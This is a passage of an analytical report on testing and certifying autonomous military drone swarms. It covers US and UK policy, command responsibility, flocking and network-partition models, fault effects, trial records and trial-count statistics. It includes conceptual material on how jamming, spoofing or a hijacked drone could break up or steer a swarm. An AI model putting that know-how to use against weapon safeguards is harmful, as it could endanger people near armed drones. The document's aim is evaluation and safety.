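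The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June, would write the existing review into law and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang points out that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. Neither had become law by early December.

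The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive in the three months since, so the 2023 text remains the latest public statement of its testing rules. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, which may contain further guidance.

Britain's approach is similar in substance. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It allows people to exercise control by setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand, without supervising it in real time. Unlike the United States, Britain is a party to the 1977 protocol, which obliges it to review new weapons. A British reviewer would still have to judge whether a swarm will stay within the limits its operator sets.

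### The argument from delay

Supporters of existing procedures also argue that if an opponent can overwhelm air defences with swarms, a state that waits for complete evidence before using its own may lose soldiers and territory in the meantime. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months, and that any discussion has to include what adversaries are doing. In its memorandum, the White House also accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

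The Pentagon is acting on this reasoning. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for the military's drone efforts is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Senate committee's bill would also create a drone command, and a staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would receive "some test and evaluation authorities". The command would then be responsible both for fielding drones quickly and for some of the testing that could delay them.

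The battlefield record is better evidence of autonomy in single drones than of swarming. Just Security discusses three cases:

- **Libya:** A UN report in 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drones were fully autonomous.
- **Russia's V2U:** Russia deployed this attack drone in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator.
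- **Operation Spiderweb:** In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the targets, and on-board software could keep a drone on course if it lost its radio signal.

In each account, individual drones find or follow targets. Many drones flew in the same operation over Russia, but they were a swarm only if they adjusted to one another, and Just Security doesn't describe them doing so. The Ukrainian groups that Militarnyi describes do coordinate, but they are small.

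The argument from delay is strong for drones that can finish an attack under jamming and weaker for large decentralised swarms, which no opponent has yet demonstrated in combat. It also supports faster testing rather than less testing. A military's own swarm doesn't become more predictable because an enemy has one, and a swarm that breaks up under jamming is of little use to the troops waiting for it. The directive already provides a waiver for urgent needs.

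### Who answers when a swarm goes wrong?

The main objection to this view is that a commander cannot fairly be held responsible for what nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon makes its own choices, it is unfair to blame the officer who sent it or the programmers who built it, and pointless to punish the machine. A decentralised swarm makes the problem harder, because the fault may not lie in any single drone's choice either.

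The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply when a swarm goes wrong without any wrongdoing by its operators. The commander can then answer only for his or her own decision to attack.

Defenders reply that the commander's decision to launch is a sufficient basis for responsibility. Suppose a commander sends forty drones against an ammunition depot, jamming splits the swarm, and one part attacks a clinic three kilometres away. If the test report included a warning that a divided swarm might leave its area, the commander knew the risk and can fairly be blamed for taking it near a clinic. If nobody had tested the swarm under jamming, and the commander knew both this and that the enemy had jammers,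 the commander gambled by launching and is responsible for that too, although a criminal court might not convict if the offence requires intent. But if thorough tests under jamming had revealed no such risk, blaming the commander would be unfair. The strike would then resemble an accident with a defective shell, and the law does not require that someone be to blame for every accident.

On current evidence, most failures of a large swarm would probably look like the gamble. The reply is therefore stronger than critics suggest, but it places a heavy burden on junior officers, who can't order new tests in the middle of a battle. That burden is fair only if someone has told them what the tests covered. Directive 3000.09 requires training that teaches commanders and operators a system's limitations, including under enemy action. A commander whose swarm was tested with twenty drones and clear radio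 links should learn that before launching two hundred into jamming.

Command responsibility is harder to apply to the scattered tanks, because the commander approved an attack on a formation and the swarm went on to hunt for its remnants. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether command responsibility would extend to an unlawful strike during that search. The commander could settle much of this in advance with an explicit order, such as one for the drones to return if the formation has broken up. An investigator would also need a record of what the drones detected, which may not exist after a jammed mission. The Senate committee's requirement to keep targeting data would help if the drones survive or transmit the data before they are lost.

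A second reply is that the state can be held responsible even when no individual can. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation if it breaks the rules of war. Victims don't have to show which officer was to blame, but they still have to show a violation, and a strike that nobody could have foreseen may not be one. The stronger claim would be that the state failed earlier, by approving a swarm it had not tested in the conditions where it meant to use it. To make that claim, victims would need the test records, which the Pentagon doesn't publish.

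## What jamming, losses and delay do to group behaviour

Jamming, losses and delay affect a swarm through several mechanisms, and some are much easier to forecast than others. Critics of certification expect stress to change a swarm's behaviour, often abruptly, while engineers who rely on models expect to be able to calculate most of the change. Which group is right depends on the kind of stress. If stress does change the behaviour, a state that approves a swarm after testing it only in calm conditions has made a serious mistake.

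### How a flock loses its direction

The best-studied abrupt change comes from physics. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, reduced flocking to a single rule. (Tamás Vicsek later worked on the flights of 100 quadcopters that Balázs and colleagues described.) In their simulation, points move at constant speed across a square, and a point that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. At each step, every point updates its heading:

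new heading = average heading of all points within a fixed radius, itself included + random error

The computer draws the error from a range of width η centred on zero, so η is the noise level. For drones, the error could stand for gusts, a poor compass or corrupted messages. Vicsek and colleagues measure order by adding the velocities as vectors and dividing the length of the sum by the length it would have if every point flew the same way. The result is 1 for a perfectly aligned flock and close to 0 for random headings.

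As the noise rises, order falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. For a very large flock at low density, Vicsek and colleagues put the threshold at about 2.9 radians, which allows each point an error of up to 83 degrees to either side at every step. Such a flock tolerates a lot of noise but then loses order with little warning. Near the threshold, order shrinks roughly as the remaining margin to the power of 0.45, so a flock that goes from 10 per cent below the threshold to 1 per cent below it loses nearly two-thirds of its remaining order. Repeated runs with the same settings also differ most near the threshold.

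Thinning out the flock has a similar effect. With very little noise, 300 points in a square five radii wide all ended up moving in one direction. The same number in a square 25 radii wide formed separate groups that moved in different directions. The result depends on how far apart the points are relative to the radius, so a jammer that cut every drone's radio range to a fifth would have much the same effect as spreading the drones five times as far apart.

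Physicists have argued since then about how sudden the change is. Vicsek and colleagues found a continuous one, and *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) describes simulations in which it stays continuous with more than 131,000 points. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) reports a later view that the change resembles the one between a liquid and a gas, with hysteresis. Hysteresis here means that the flock breaks up at one noise level and re-forms at a lower one. It might stay together until the noise reaches 2.5, for instance, but not re-form until the noise drops to 2.

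If the change is continuous, an operator can see the swarm become ragged before it loses its direction. If there is hysteresis, the swarm may collapse with little warning and stay disordered even after the jamming eases to a level it coped with earlier. A forecast would then need the swarm's history as well as its current conditions.

These results are for points, not drones, and *Phase transitions in swarming systems* notes that the noise threshold depends on density and on the size of the system. An engineer can infer that a swarm that steers by averaging headings probably has a threshold, but can't use these results to determine the safe noise level for fifty aircraft.

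### How a radio network breaks apart

Partition is easier to forecast because it is mostly geometry. Suppose 100 drones are scattered at random over one square kilometre, each with a radio range of 140 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 6.2 per cent of the area, so a drone has about six others in range on average. The chance that it has none is about one in 470. For n drones on one square kilometre with a range of r kilometres, the average number of isolated drones is approximately:

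n × exp(−n × π × r²)

For 100 drones, the formula gives an average of about 0.2 isolated drones. If the swarm loses half its drones at random, the survivors have about three neighbours each and the average rises to 2.3, eleven times as many. The chance that at least one drone is cut off rises from about one in five to nine in ten.

The formula does not account for the edges of the square, so it underestimates the number of isolated drones. A drone on the boundary has half its radio circle outside the square, where there are no other drones. Correcting for this raises the average to a little under one isolated drone for the full swarm and a little under four for the half-strength swarm.

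Counting isolated drones also misses larger fragments. In a big network of randomly scattered radios, one connected group dominates as long as the average radio has more than about 4.5 others in range. Below that, the network splits into small groups. In the example, the average drops to 4.5 when about 73 drones are left. The first twenty losses therefore damage the network much less than the next twenty, although a swarm this small breaks up over a range of losses.

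Jamming can be worse than losses. If all 100 drones keep flying but a jammer halves their radio range to 70 metres, the formula gives 21 isolated drones. Halving the range isolates more drones than losing half the swarm because the formula squares the range.

Real drones don't scatter at random, and the same 100 drones in a square grid with 100 metres between neighbours form one connected network. A large grid still breaks up once random losses leave fewer than about 59 per cent of its drones. Hildmann and colleagues suggest that a swarm could repair its network by increasing its spacing to reach a member it has lost contact with. In the random example, though, spreading out by 20 per cent could backfire, because it would reduce the average number of neighbours from 6.2 to 4.3, below the level at which one group dominates.

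An engineer can do all of this arithmetic before take-off, provided someone has measured the radio range under jamming. The engineer can use it to predict, for example, how well a swarm can keep a shared count of its strikes, but not what the fragments will do next.

### Steering by old positions

Delayed messages can change what a swarm does even if every message arrives. *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (Szwaykowska, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) shows this for robots that try to keep a preferred speed and are attracted to one another. Because of the delay, each robot is attracted to the others' past positions. When the group travels north, those positions lie to the south, so the attraction slows the group. A longer delay puts them further back and slows the group more.

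For identical robots, in the model's own units, where the preferred speed is 1:

speed² = 1 − strength of attraction × share of links working × delay

With an attraction of 0.8 and every link working, the group travels at 0.77 of its preferred speed when the delay is 0.5 and at 0.45 when the delay is 1. When the delay reaches 1.25, the group stops travelling and the robots form a ring around a stationary centre, some circling clockwise and others anticlockwise. Above a delay of about 1.7, they circle a fixed point in a tight group. Late messages alone could therefore make a travelling swarm stop and circle, even if every robot ran the same code and had no faults.

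The formula also implies that broken links let the group keep travelling at longer delays, because they weaken the attraction that brakes it. If a fifth of the links fail, the group stops travelling at a delay of about 1.56 instead of 1.25. Jamming that slows some messages and destroys others therefore has two opposing effects, and an engineer who studied only one of them could predict a change in the wrong direction.

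In simulations, the same three patterns persisted when more than half of the links were missing, and the theory remained a good approximation with as few as twenty robots. With fewer than ten, many other patterns appeared. A swarm that has taken heavy losses may therefore behave in ways that nobody saw at full strength.

The experiment is less convincing than its result suggests. Szwaykowska and colleagues combined four wheeled robots with 46 simulated ones and delayed all position data by 2.5 seconds. They predicted a ring with a radius of 0.6 metres and measured 0.601. But the formula for the radius doesn't contain the delay, so the match is weak evidence about the effect of delay. They also tested only one delay. With the experiment's settings, the speed formula predicts that the swarm stops travelling at a delay of about 7 seconds, nearly three times the delay they used, so the experiment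 didn't come close to testing the switch in behaviour that makes the theory interesting.

The model also removes links at random, regardless of distance, and keeps the remaining ones fixed, whereas a drone's radio links fail mostly with distance and change as it flies. The theory makes a precise prediction about delay that still needs to be tested on drones.

### Why a half-working robot can be worse than a dead one

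*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examines whether swarms are robust, which many roboticists took for granted earlier this century. It uses failure mode and effect analysis, a safety engineering method of listing everything that can break and working out the consequences. The robots stay together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it. The paper considers six faults and five group behaviours, or thirty combinations. Half have no effect on the swarm, nine have a minor effect and six are serious.

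All six serious cases involve a robot that can't move but otherwise works. It continues to send radio messages, so its neighbours treat it as a member of the swarm and stay close to it, which holds the group back. A robot that loses all power at once is the least serious case, because the others drive round it.

The ranking would be different for armed drones. Winfield and Nembrini class a robot with a failed radio as a minor problem, since it wanders off and the rest carry on without it. They add that a loose robot may be undesirable in some circumstances. A drone carrying a warhead is clearly such a case, because it could endanger people even if the swarm can complete its task without it.

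Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect with ten small wheeled robots. Their swarm also moves towards a beacon, but no robot can tell in which direction the beacon lies. Each one detects only whether the beacon is shining on it or another robot is in the way. Lit robots keep slightly farther from their neighbours than shaded ones, and this small difference makes the whole group drift towards the light. At least five robots are necessary, so the movement really is emergent. The researchers disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case:

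| Disabled robots | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance unhindered) | 328 seconds |
| One, completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two, completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One, with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two, with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in six runs out of ten |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, while a half-working one delayed it by more than nine minutes. The half-working robot went on flashing its infrared signal, and the others kept turning back towards it. The times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds in runs with one half-working robot, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

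Bjerknes and Winfield then calculated that the time a swarm of this kind needs to get clear of a half-working robot grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. This is because a bigger swarm moves more slowly and has farther to go before its last robot is clear. A bigger swarm also has more breakdowns. If each robot fails once every eight hours on average, a swarm of forty needs nearly an hour to get clear, and four or five more robots will fail in that time. In the model, the swarm can cope with at most 10 per cent of its robots out of action, which is four, so its reliability is only about 0.5. Above some size, robots fail faster than the swarm can leave them behind, and it stops moving.

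Adding robots can make a swarm less reliable, contrary to the intuition that a larger swarm has more spares. But if each robot lasts 24 hours on average instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

The numbers come from trials with ten robots, and the model treats every breakdown as the worst kind. The numbers do not carry over directly to aircraft, because a quadcopter whose motors die falls and stops being an anchor. The nearest equivalent in the air is probably a drone that hovers in place because of a navigation fault while its radio still reports it as healthy. A rate equation that only subtracts broken drones from the total would miss the effect of such a drone.

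*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) examines the same problem and concludes that robots must actively detect and handle faults if a swarm is to operate for long. It notes that most earlier fault-detection studies introduced faults suddenly, whereas its own example is debris building up on a motor. A gradual fault is harder to detect because a drone flying at 80 per cent of its normal speed looks much like one flying into the wind.

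### One cause, many drones

The analysis by Winfield and Nembrini covered only faults inside individual robots. The causes that disable many drones at once usually lie outside them.

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay for a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Part of a double helix formation drifted out of shape, and 89 drones came down without hurting anyone. According to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026), 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge.

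The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" in a statement quoted in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. By the company's account, the change made the drones' positions less accurate, which triggered emergency landings, and drones that reached the edge of the permitted area shut down and dropped. It said the problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) classed the accident partly as a data-link occurrence and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year.

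The show was almost certainly not a decentralised swarm. *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) describes such shows as pre-programmed flights in contact with a wider control system, and Vásárhelyi says much the same of the large shows he knows. The accident is therefore not evidence about flocking rules, but it is still relevant because a decentralised swarm that relies on one radio band and one satellite system would be exposed to the same disturbance.

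The accident partly supports the case for built-in limits, since SkyMagic says no drone crossed the safety boundary. It also casts some doubt on forecasting, because a full rehearsal at the same site did not reveal the problem. Switching off and falling is a safe response for a light-show drone over water, but a bad one for an armed drone over a street.

An earlier accident in Melbourne had a different shared cause, ordinary weather. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* covers a July 2023 show with 500 drones run from a ground control station. Soon after launch, the pilot saw that several drones were out of position, but the swarm automatically began to move towards the show area. DroneXL (2025) reports that the wind at times reached double the manufacturer's stated limit of 8 metres per second, that some drones collided in mid-air and that 427 were lost. That is 85 per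 cent of the swarm, compared with 9 per cent in Sydney.

Losses with a shared cause can also do more harm than the same number of random losses. In the earlier example of 100 drones on one square kilometre, if 15 fail at random, the formula gives about 0.5 isolated drones among the rest, so the network is hardly affected. A jammer that silences a strip 150 metres wide across the whole area also removes about 15 drones, but it splits the swarm in two because the strip is wider than the radio range. A test that switches off drones at random would badly underestimate this danger.

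### False reports from compromised drones

An enemy who takes over one drone, or imitates its radio, can steer the others rather than just remove that drone. If drone A in the row of four had been hijacked, the others would have followed it west, just as they did when it avoided the mast. Any swarm that agrees by plain averaging has this weakness, because a single member that never changes its value slowly pulls all the others towards it.

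Winfield and Nembrini suggest that swarms may tolerate even robots that actively work against the group, but they analysed random faults, whereas an attacker can choose when to act and what messages to send.

Control theorists have developed a defence called resilient consensus. In its simplest form, each drone ignores the most extreme values it receives. The designer decides how many compromised neighbours a drone should withstand, a number usually written F. The drone then discards up to F values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F below its own, starting with the lowest, and averages the rest with its own. Suppose a drone has a heading of 0 degrees and its five neighbours report 2, 1, −1, −2 and 90. A plain average would turn it by 15 degrees. With F = 1, it discards 90 and −2 and turns by half a degree.

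The honest drones are mathematically guaranteed to agree on a value within the range they started from, whatever the compromised drones send, if two conditions hold. First, no honest drone can have more than F compromised neighbours. Second, the network must be connected densely enough that, in any two separate groups of drones, at least one drone has 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. If F is one, that drone needs at least three outside neighbours.

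The second condition is hard to meet over a battlefield. In the random example, five or six of the 100 drones have fewer than three neighbours even before any losses, and two such drones are enough to break the condition. After the swarm loses half its members, about 40 per cent of the survivors have fewer than three neighbours. An enemy can therefore jam the swarm first, so that the condition fails, and then deceive it.

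The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the value the drones agree on is correct. A drone sending false values can still shift the result slightly if those values stay within the range of honest ones. If false satellite signals cause the same error in every drone, all the honest drones will report that error and agree on it. The defence can also block correct information in ordinary operation. In the row of four, B would discard A's new heading as an outlier, so a genuine warning about a mast from a single drone would not spread to the others.

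### Learned controllers outside their training conditions

With a hand-written rule, an engineer can work out what a drone will do when its messages stop. In the row of four, a drone that hears nobody averages only its own heading and flies straight on. A neural network has no such rule to read. Training adjusts its response to situations like those in the training data. It still produces a command in an unfamiliar situation, but nothing in the training ensures that the command is sensible. A drone trained with five or six neighbours always in range may behave oddly when it has none.

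The recent evidence concerns mild changes in conditions. When Gadipudi and colleagues enlarged the team or removed the safety filter, the robots that collided were still doing what they had learned in training. Choi and colleagues had better results but didn't test limited radio range. Jamming changes a drone's inputs far more than a few extra team-mates do, so these results give little reason for confidence about how a swarm will behave when jammed.

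Developers can train the controller with lost messages, late messages and false positions. This should help it handle the disturbances they think of, but its behaviour then depends on how well they guessed the enemy's methods. An enemy who learns what the training covered has a good reason to try something else.

### What engineers can forecast, and how to test the rest

Engineers can already forecast partition and the effect of drones that break down independently, because both follow from quantities that a test team can measure on one or two drones. On paper, the theory of delay is nearly as advanced. Theory predicts a threshold for the loss of a common direction, but not where it lies for a particular swarm. The effect of half-working drones is partly predictable, because an engineer can list the possible faults in advance but needs trials to find out how strongly each fault holds back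 the other drones.

Forecasts about compromised drones and failures with a shared cause can only be conditional. An engineer can say what happens if a jammer silences a strip 150 metres wide, or if an enemy controls two drones, but not how likely either event is. For learned controllers, engineers have no general theory to start from and must rely on tests.

A single series of outdoor flights could answer many of the open questions. A team would fly about fifty drones running a fixed decentralised algorithm, fit its models using only calm flights, and publish its forecasts before testing the swarm under stress. At first, software on each drone can stand in for a jammer by discarding messages from beyond a chosen distance and delaying the rest by a chosen time.

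The team would then shorten the radio range step by step until the swarm broke up, and lengthen it again to see whether the swarm recovered at the same range. A difference between the break-up and recovery ranges would suggest hysteresis. The team would increase the delay in the same way and look for the predicted switch from travelling to circling. It would silence fifteen drones at random in some flights and fifteen in a strip in others. It would also have one or two drones hover while still transmitting. Finally, it would repeat the series with a learned controller that had not been trained under these conditions.

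If the swarm repeatedly broke up close to the forecast range, critics would find it hard to maintain that this kind of swarm's behaviour in calm conditions is a poor guide to its behaviour under stress. If the breaking point varied between identical flights, or if the swarm failed to recover when its links came back, an authority would have to insist on very wide margins or refuse approval. The team would still have to repeat some flights with a real jammer, because a jammer can disturb satellite positioning as well as messages, and its effect on each drone changes as the drone turns.

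## How predictions have matched real swarms, and how much testing certification would take

No team appears to have published forecasts for a large decentralised swarm and then tested them under stress. Existing comparisons involve smaller swarms or were made after the event, and nearly all come from calm conditions. They still give some idea of which forecasts are accurate, which helps in working out how many trials an authority would need.

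### Five robots and a fire exit

The 2024 cloakroom study by Abeywickrama and colleagues is the most complete comparison because it follows one task from a formal model to real robots. Five robots, each 25 centimetres across, started in the delivery area along one wall of a square room 3.7 metres wide and had to find three carriers and bring them back. A forbidden zone of 0.85 by 1.85 metres lay in front of the fire exit on the far side. Only one robot at a time was supposed to enter the half-metre buffer zone around the forbidden zone.

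The team checked about 55 properties of models built from the simulation data. The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level, but the ten detailed simulations and the five real trials disagreed about how badly:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot is in the forbidden zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot is in the buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
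| A single robot is in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simple simulator was further off. In the model built from its data, a robot was in the forbidden zone in only 14 of 200 one-second steps. The problem looked worse as the tests became more realistic, and an engineer who relied on the detailed simulator would have underestimated crowding near the exit by a factor of four.

The agreement that robots broke the rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had programmed them to avoid the exit and the tape marking the zones had no effect on them. The forbidden zone covers about 11.5 per cent of the floor. If five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in it about 46 per cent of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. This estimate is closer to the real 73 seconds than the detailed simulation was, though that may be luck, since the robots started on the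 far side of the room. Almost any model would have predicted a violation here, so the study can't show whether layered evidence would catch one that is hard to foresee. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding a Bluetooth beacon at the exit so that robots can avoid it. Repeating the comparison with the beacon would be a much harder test, because the models would have to predict rare mistakes.

Some of the gap between simulation and reality could be chance. Five trials of 200 seconds each total less than 17 minutes, and the averages were published without the spread between trials. The tracking cameras also lost sight of robots, for instance when they were underneath a carrier. Position data were available for 79 to 90 per cent of the time, and one robot went missing for 22.8 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect the difference might shrink over many trials, but say that running that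 many physical trials would cost too much.

The exercise still helped the designers by showing that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding one another than working, which could leave a swarm permanently busy but getting nothing done. Its limits matter more to an authority, because five robots in one small room can't show how fifty drones behave when their radio network splits or when they approach a tipping point. In theoretical work on delayed messages, groups of fewer than ten produced many patterns that larger swarms did not.

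### A hundred drones in traffic

Balázs and colleagues flew 100 quadcopters, which are much closer to the machines in dispute. They compared the flight with their simulator on effective speed, which is how fast the drones progress towards their destinations. The real drones averaged 3.57 metres per second, and the simulator, set to the same number of drones, flight layers and travel speed, gave 3.52. An error of under 2 per cent is impressive for a group that size, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict a swarm's group behaviour.

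Although the average matched the simulation well, the closest approaches, which matter more for collision limits and rules of engagement, were less reassuring. No drones collided, but a few times a pair came within the 3-metre safety distance, and the smallest separation was 1.5 metres. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone who repeats the flight to allow for a larger difference between simulation and reality and to make the drones avoid one another from farther away.

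The comparison was also easy in two respects. The team matched the simulator's settings to the flight, so they were checking the simulator rather than testing a forecast published in advance. They also required stable satellite positioning and normal flying conditions, and a ground station sent corrections that improved the drones' position data. If jamming had removed those corrections, the drones would have needed more room.

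There is little public evidence from other large flights. Balázs and colleagues knew of very few groups that had coordinated more than a handful of drones outdoors in real time. A 2017 US Air Force video shows about 100 miniature aircraft flying together, but Balázs and colleagues did not count it as a scientific result because it gives no details of how the aircraft coordinated.

### DARPA's mock town

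The largest military trials with published measurements come from OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to develop swarms for infantry units in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the programme's last exercise, in a mock town on the Fort Campbell army base. Tags around the town represented enemy fighters and bombs. A drone disabled by a tag flew back to its launch area.

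*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) compared one team's real mission with 20 simulated runs of the same plan. It counted blockages, in which a vehicle can't find a route because something is in the way. A blocked drone hovers and wastes its battery. The real mission had 31 new blockages at the start. The simulated runs averaged 38, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the real figure was within one standard deviation of the average. Real and simulated blockages also had similar timing over the hour, with a correlation of 0.82.

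The correlation of 0.996 that Brown and Adams report for how long blockages lasted makes the simulator look more accurate than it was. In both the real mission and the simulation, the great majority of blockages lasted less than 30 seconds, and that group dominates the correlation. The real mission had 46 blockages of between 30 seconds and a minute, while the simulation averaged 17, nearly two-thirds fewer. Part of the difference probably comes from extra orders that the human commander gave during the real mission, which Brown and Adams left out of the simulation, but an authority that saw only the correlation would not suspect such a large shortfall.

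In the simulation, many drones got in each other's way around one building, but no blockages occurred there in the real mission because the building was heavily defended and the drones were disabled as they approached. The simulator did not include an enemy. Brown and Adams consider this acceptable for planning, since nobody can know beforehand exactly what an adversary will do, but they add that fully understanding how a mission will turn out requires a simulated adversary.

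They chose this mission because the radio network had no outages that day, which kept the records consistent. They did not use the next day's mission, in which gusts of up to 29 miles per hour led to abnormal operations. The choice makes sense for a study of congestion, but it excluded the conditions that matter most in this dispute.

This swarm was also only partly decentralised. The drones planned their own routes, but a central dispatcher assigned the tasks and relayed the messages. The other main team, led by Northrop Grumman, also relied on central software. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that one operator controlled 174 of its vehicles at once, but that nobody could command the swarm if the central tasking software failed. It also describes failures that spread. When one robot couldn't complete a task, others had to take over, and if that didn't work, the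 commander had to rethink the plan. Most such failures began with a single robot that had misjudged its position or couldn't find its way.

### Flights without satellites or radio

Researchers have begun to fly small groups in harsher conditions. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) describes outdoor flights in which three drones hovered using satellite positioning until software switched it off for all three at once. They kept their formation without colliding, using only measurements of where the others were, but the whole formation drifted 100 metres at up to 7 metres per second.

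Whether this counts as a success depends on the requirement. The drones would have met any rule about spacing but broken almost any rule about staying inside a boundary. In an earlier example, a quadcopter with ordinary position error needed a 40-metre margin at a boundary, and this formation would have drifted through it. The drift also depends on swarm size, so an engineer can't assume that thirty drones would drift the same distance as three.

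*Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that uses neither satellite positioning nor radio messages between drones. Each drone tracks the others with its own sensors, and the group surrounds whatever it is protecting. The paper reports that real robots detected, encircled and intercepted hostile drones. Because the drones send no messages, lost messages can't make the swarm's behaviour unpredictable, but the drones also can't keep a shared count of their attacks.

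Other recent results give only limited evidence that swarms can withstand stress. In *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026), losing 10 per cent of messages added at most 0.8 seconds to a search of nearly four minutes. But the flights were simulated, and a jammer can block a much larger share of messages. Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* states that the company's defensive swarm remained effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. This is the manufacturer's own account, and swarms are expected to survive independent failures of this kind.

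Armed demonstrations have had a different purpose. In January, DefenseScoop (2026) reported a live strike in Florida in which one operator used three types of armed drone to hit targets at nearly the same time. A defence official called it the first strike of its kind on US soil. The strike is evidence that one person can direct such an attack, but not that anyone can predict what the drones would do without that person.

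### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a swarm completes n independent trials without breaking a rule. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because it may simply have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance. The answer, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is:

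upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| Trials with no failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

Even if the five real cloakroom robots had kept away from the fire exit in all five trials, the results would still have been consistent with a swarm that fails nearly half the time. A thousand clean runs in the simple simulator would have given an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate, but only for the simulated swarm. Those runs could not have reduced the uncertainty about whether the simulator was right, which was the larger problem in the cloakroom.

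A flight of 100 drones is 100 trials of the motors but only one trial of the group's behaviour. Twenty flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather, radio conditions and probably batch of batteries, so an authority learns less from them than from twenty flights spread over a year. If the team changes the software after a failure, it has to start counting trials again.

Reaching a bound of 1 per cent is feasible. At ten flights a week, the 299 flights required would take about seven months. If a swarm of fifty drones lost 2 per cent of them on each flight, about 300 drones would be lost during testing. The most expensive vehicle in the team that Brown and Adams studied cost $3,900, so at that price the losses would come to less than $1.2 million, which is small for a weapons programme. A bound of 0.1 per cent would take nearly six years at the same pace.

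A swarm can also fail this test even if it is more reliable than required. With a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the 1 per cent limit, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. The authority could allow one failure, but this would raise the number of flights to about 473.

Testing may be limited more by places to fly than by money. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms can't get access to test areas with battlefield conditions. Results from different tests are also hard to compare. According to Defense One (2026), various parts of the US military ran 67 counter-drone tests between September and December, but nobody could see all the data in a form that allowed informed comparisons between systems tested in different places. Those tests were of defences against drones,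 but swarm tests could easily have the same problem. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a large experiment this year in which British, American and Australian troops tried out drone swarms. Such experiments will help with certification only if the teams write down their forecasts beforehand and record the results in a common format.

Engineers can learn more from each flight by measuring how close the swarm came to failing. Suppose thirty flights near a boundary all stay inside it. Counting passes alone gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate. If the team also measures the drones' stopping distance and finds an average of 10 metres with a standard deviation of 2, a 20-metre margin is five standard deviations above the average and looks very safe. But thirty ordinary flights can't show what happens in rare extreme cases, such as when a false satellite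 signal moves the whole swarm instead of adding a few metres to the usual stopping distance.

The choice of measurement can also mislead. In simulations before the exercise, Brown and Adams found that placing drones farther apart in the launch area caused more blockages but reduced the total time drones spent blocked. Tightly packed drones had fewer blockages because each one lasted longer. A limit on the number of blockages would therefore have favoured the tighter layout, even though its drones spent more time blocked.

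### Another size, another town, another version

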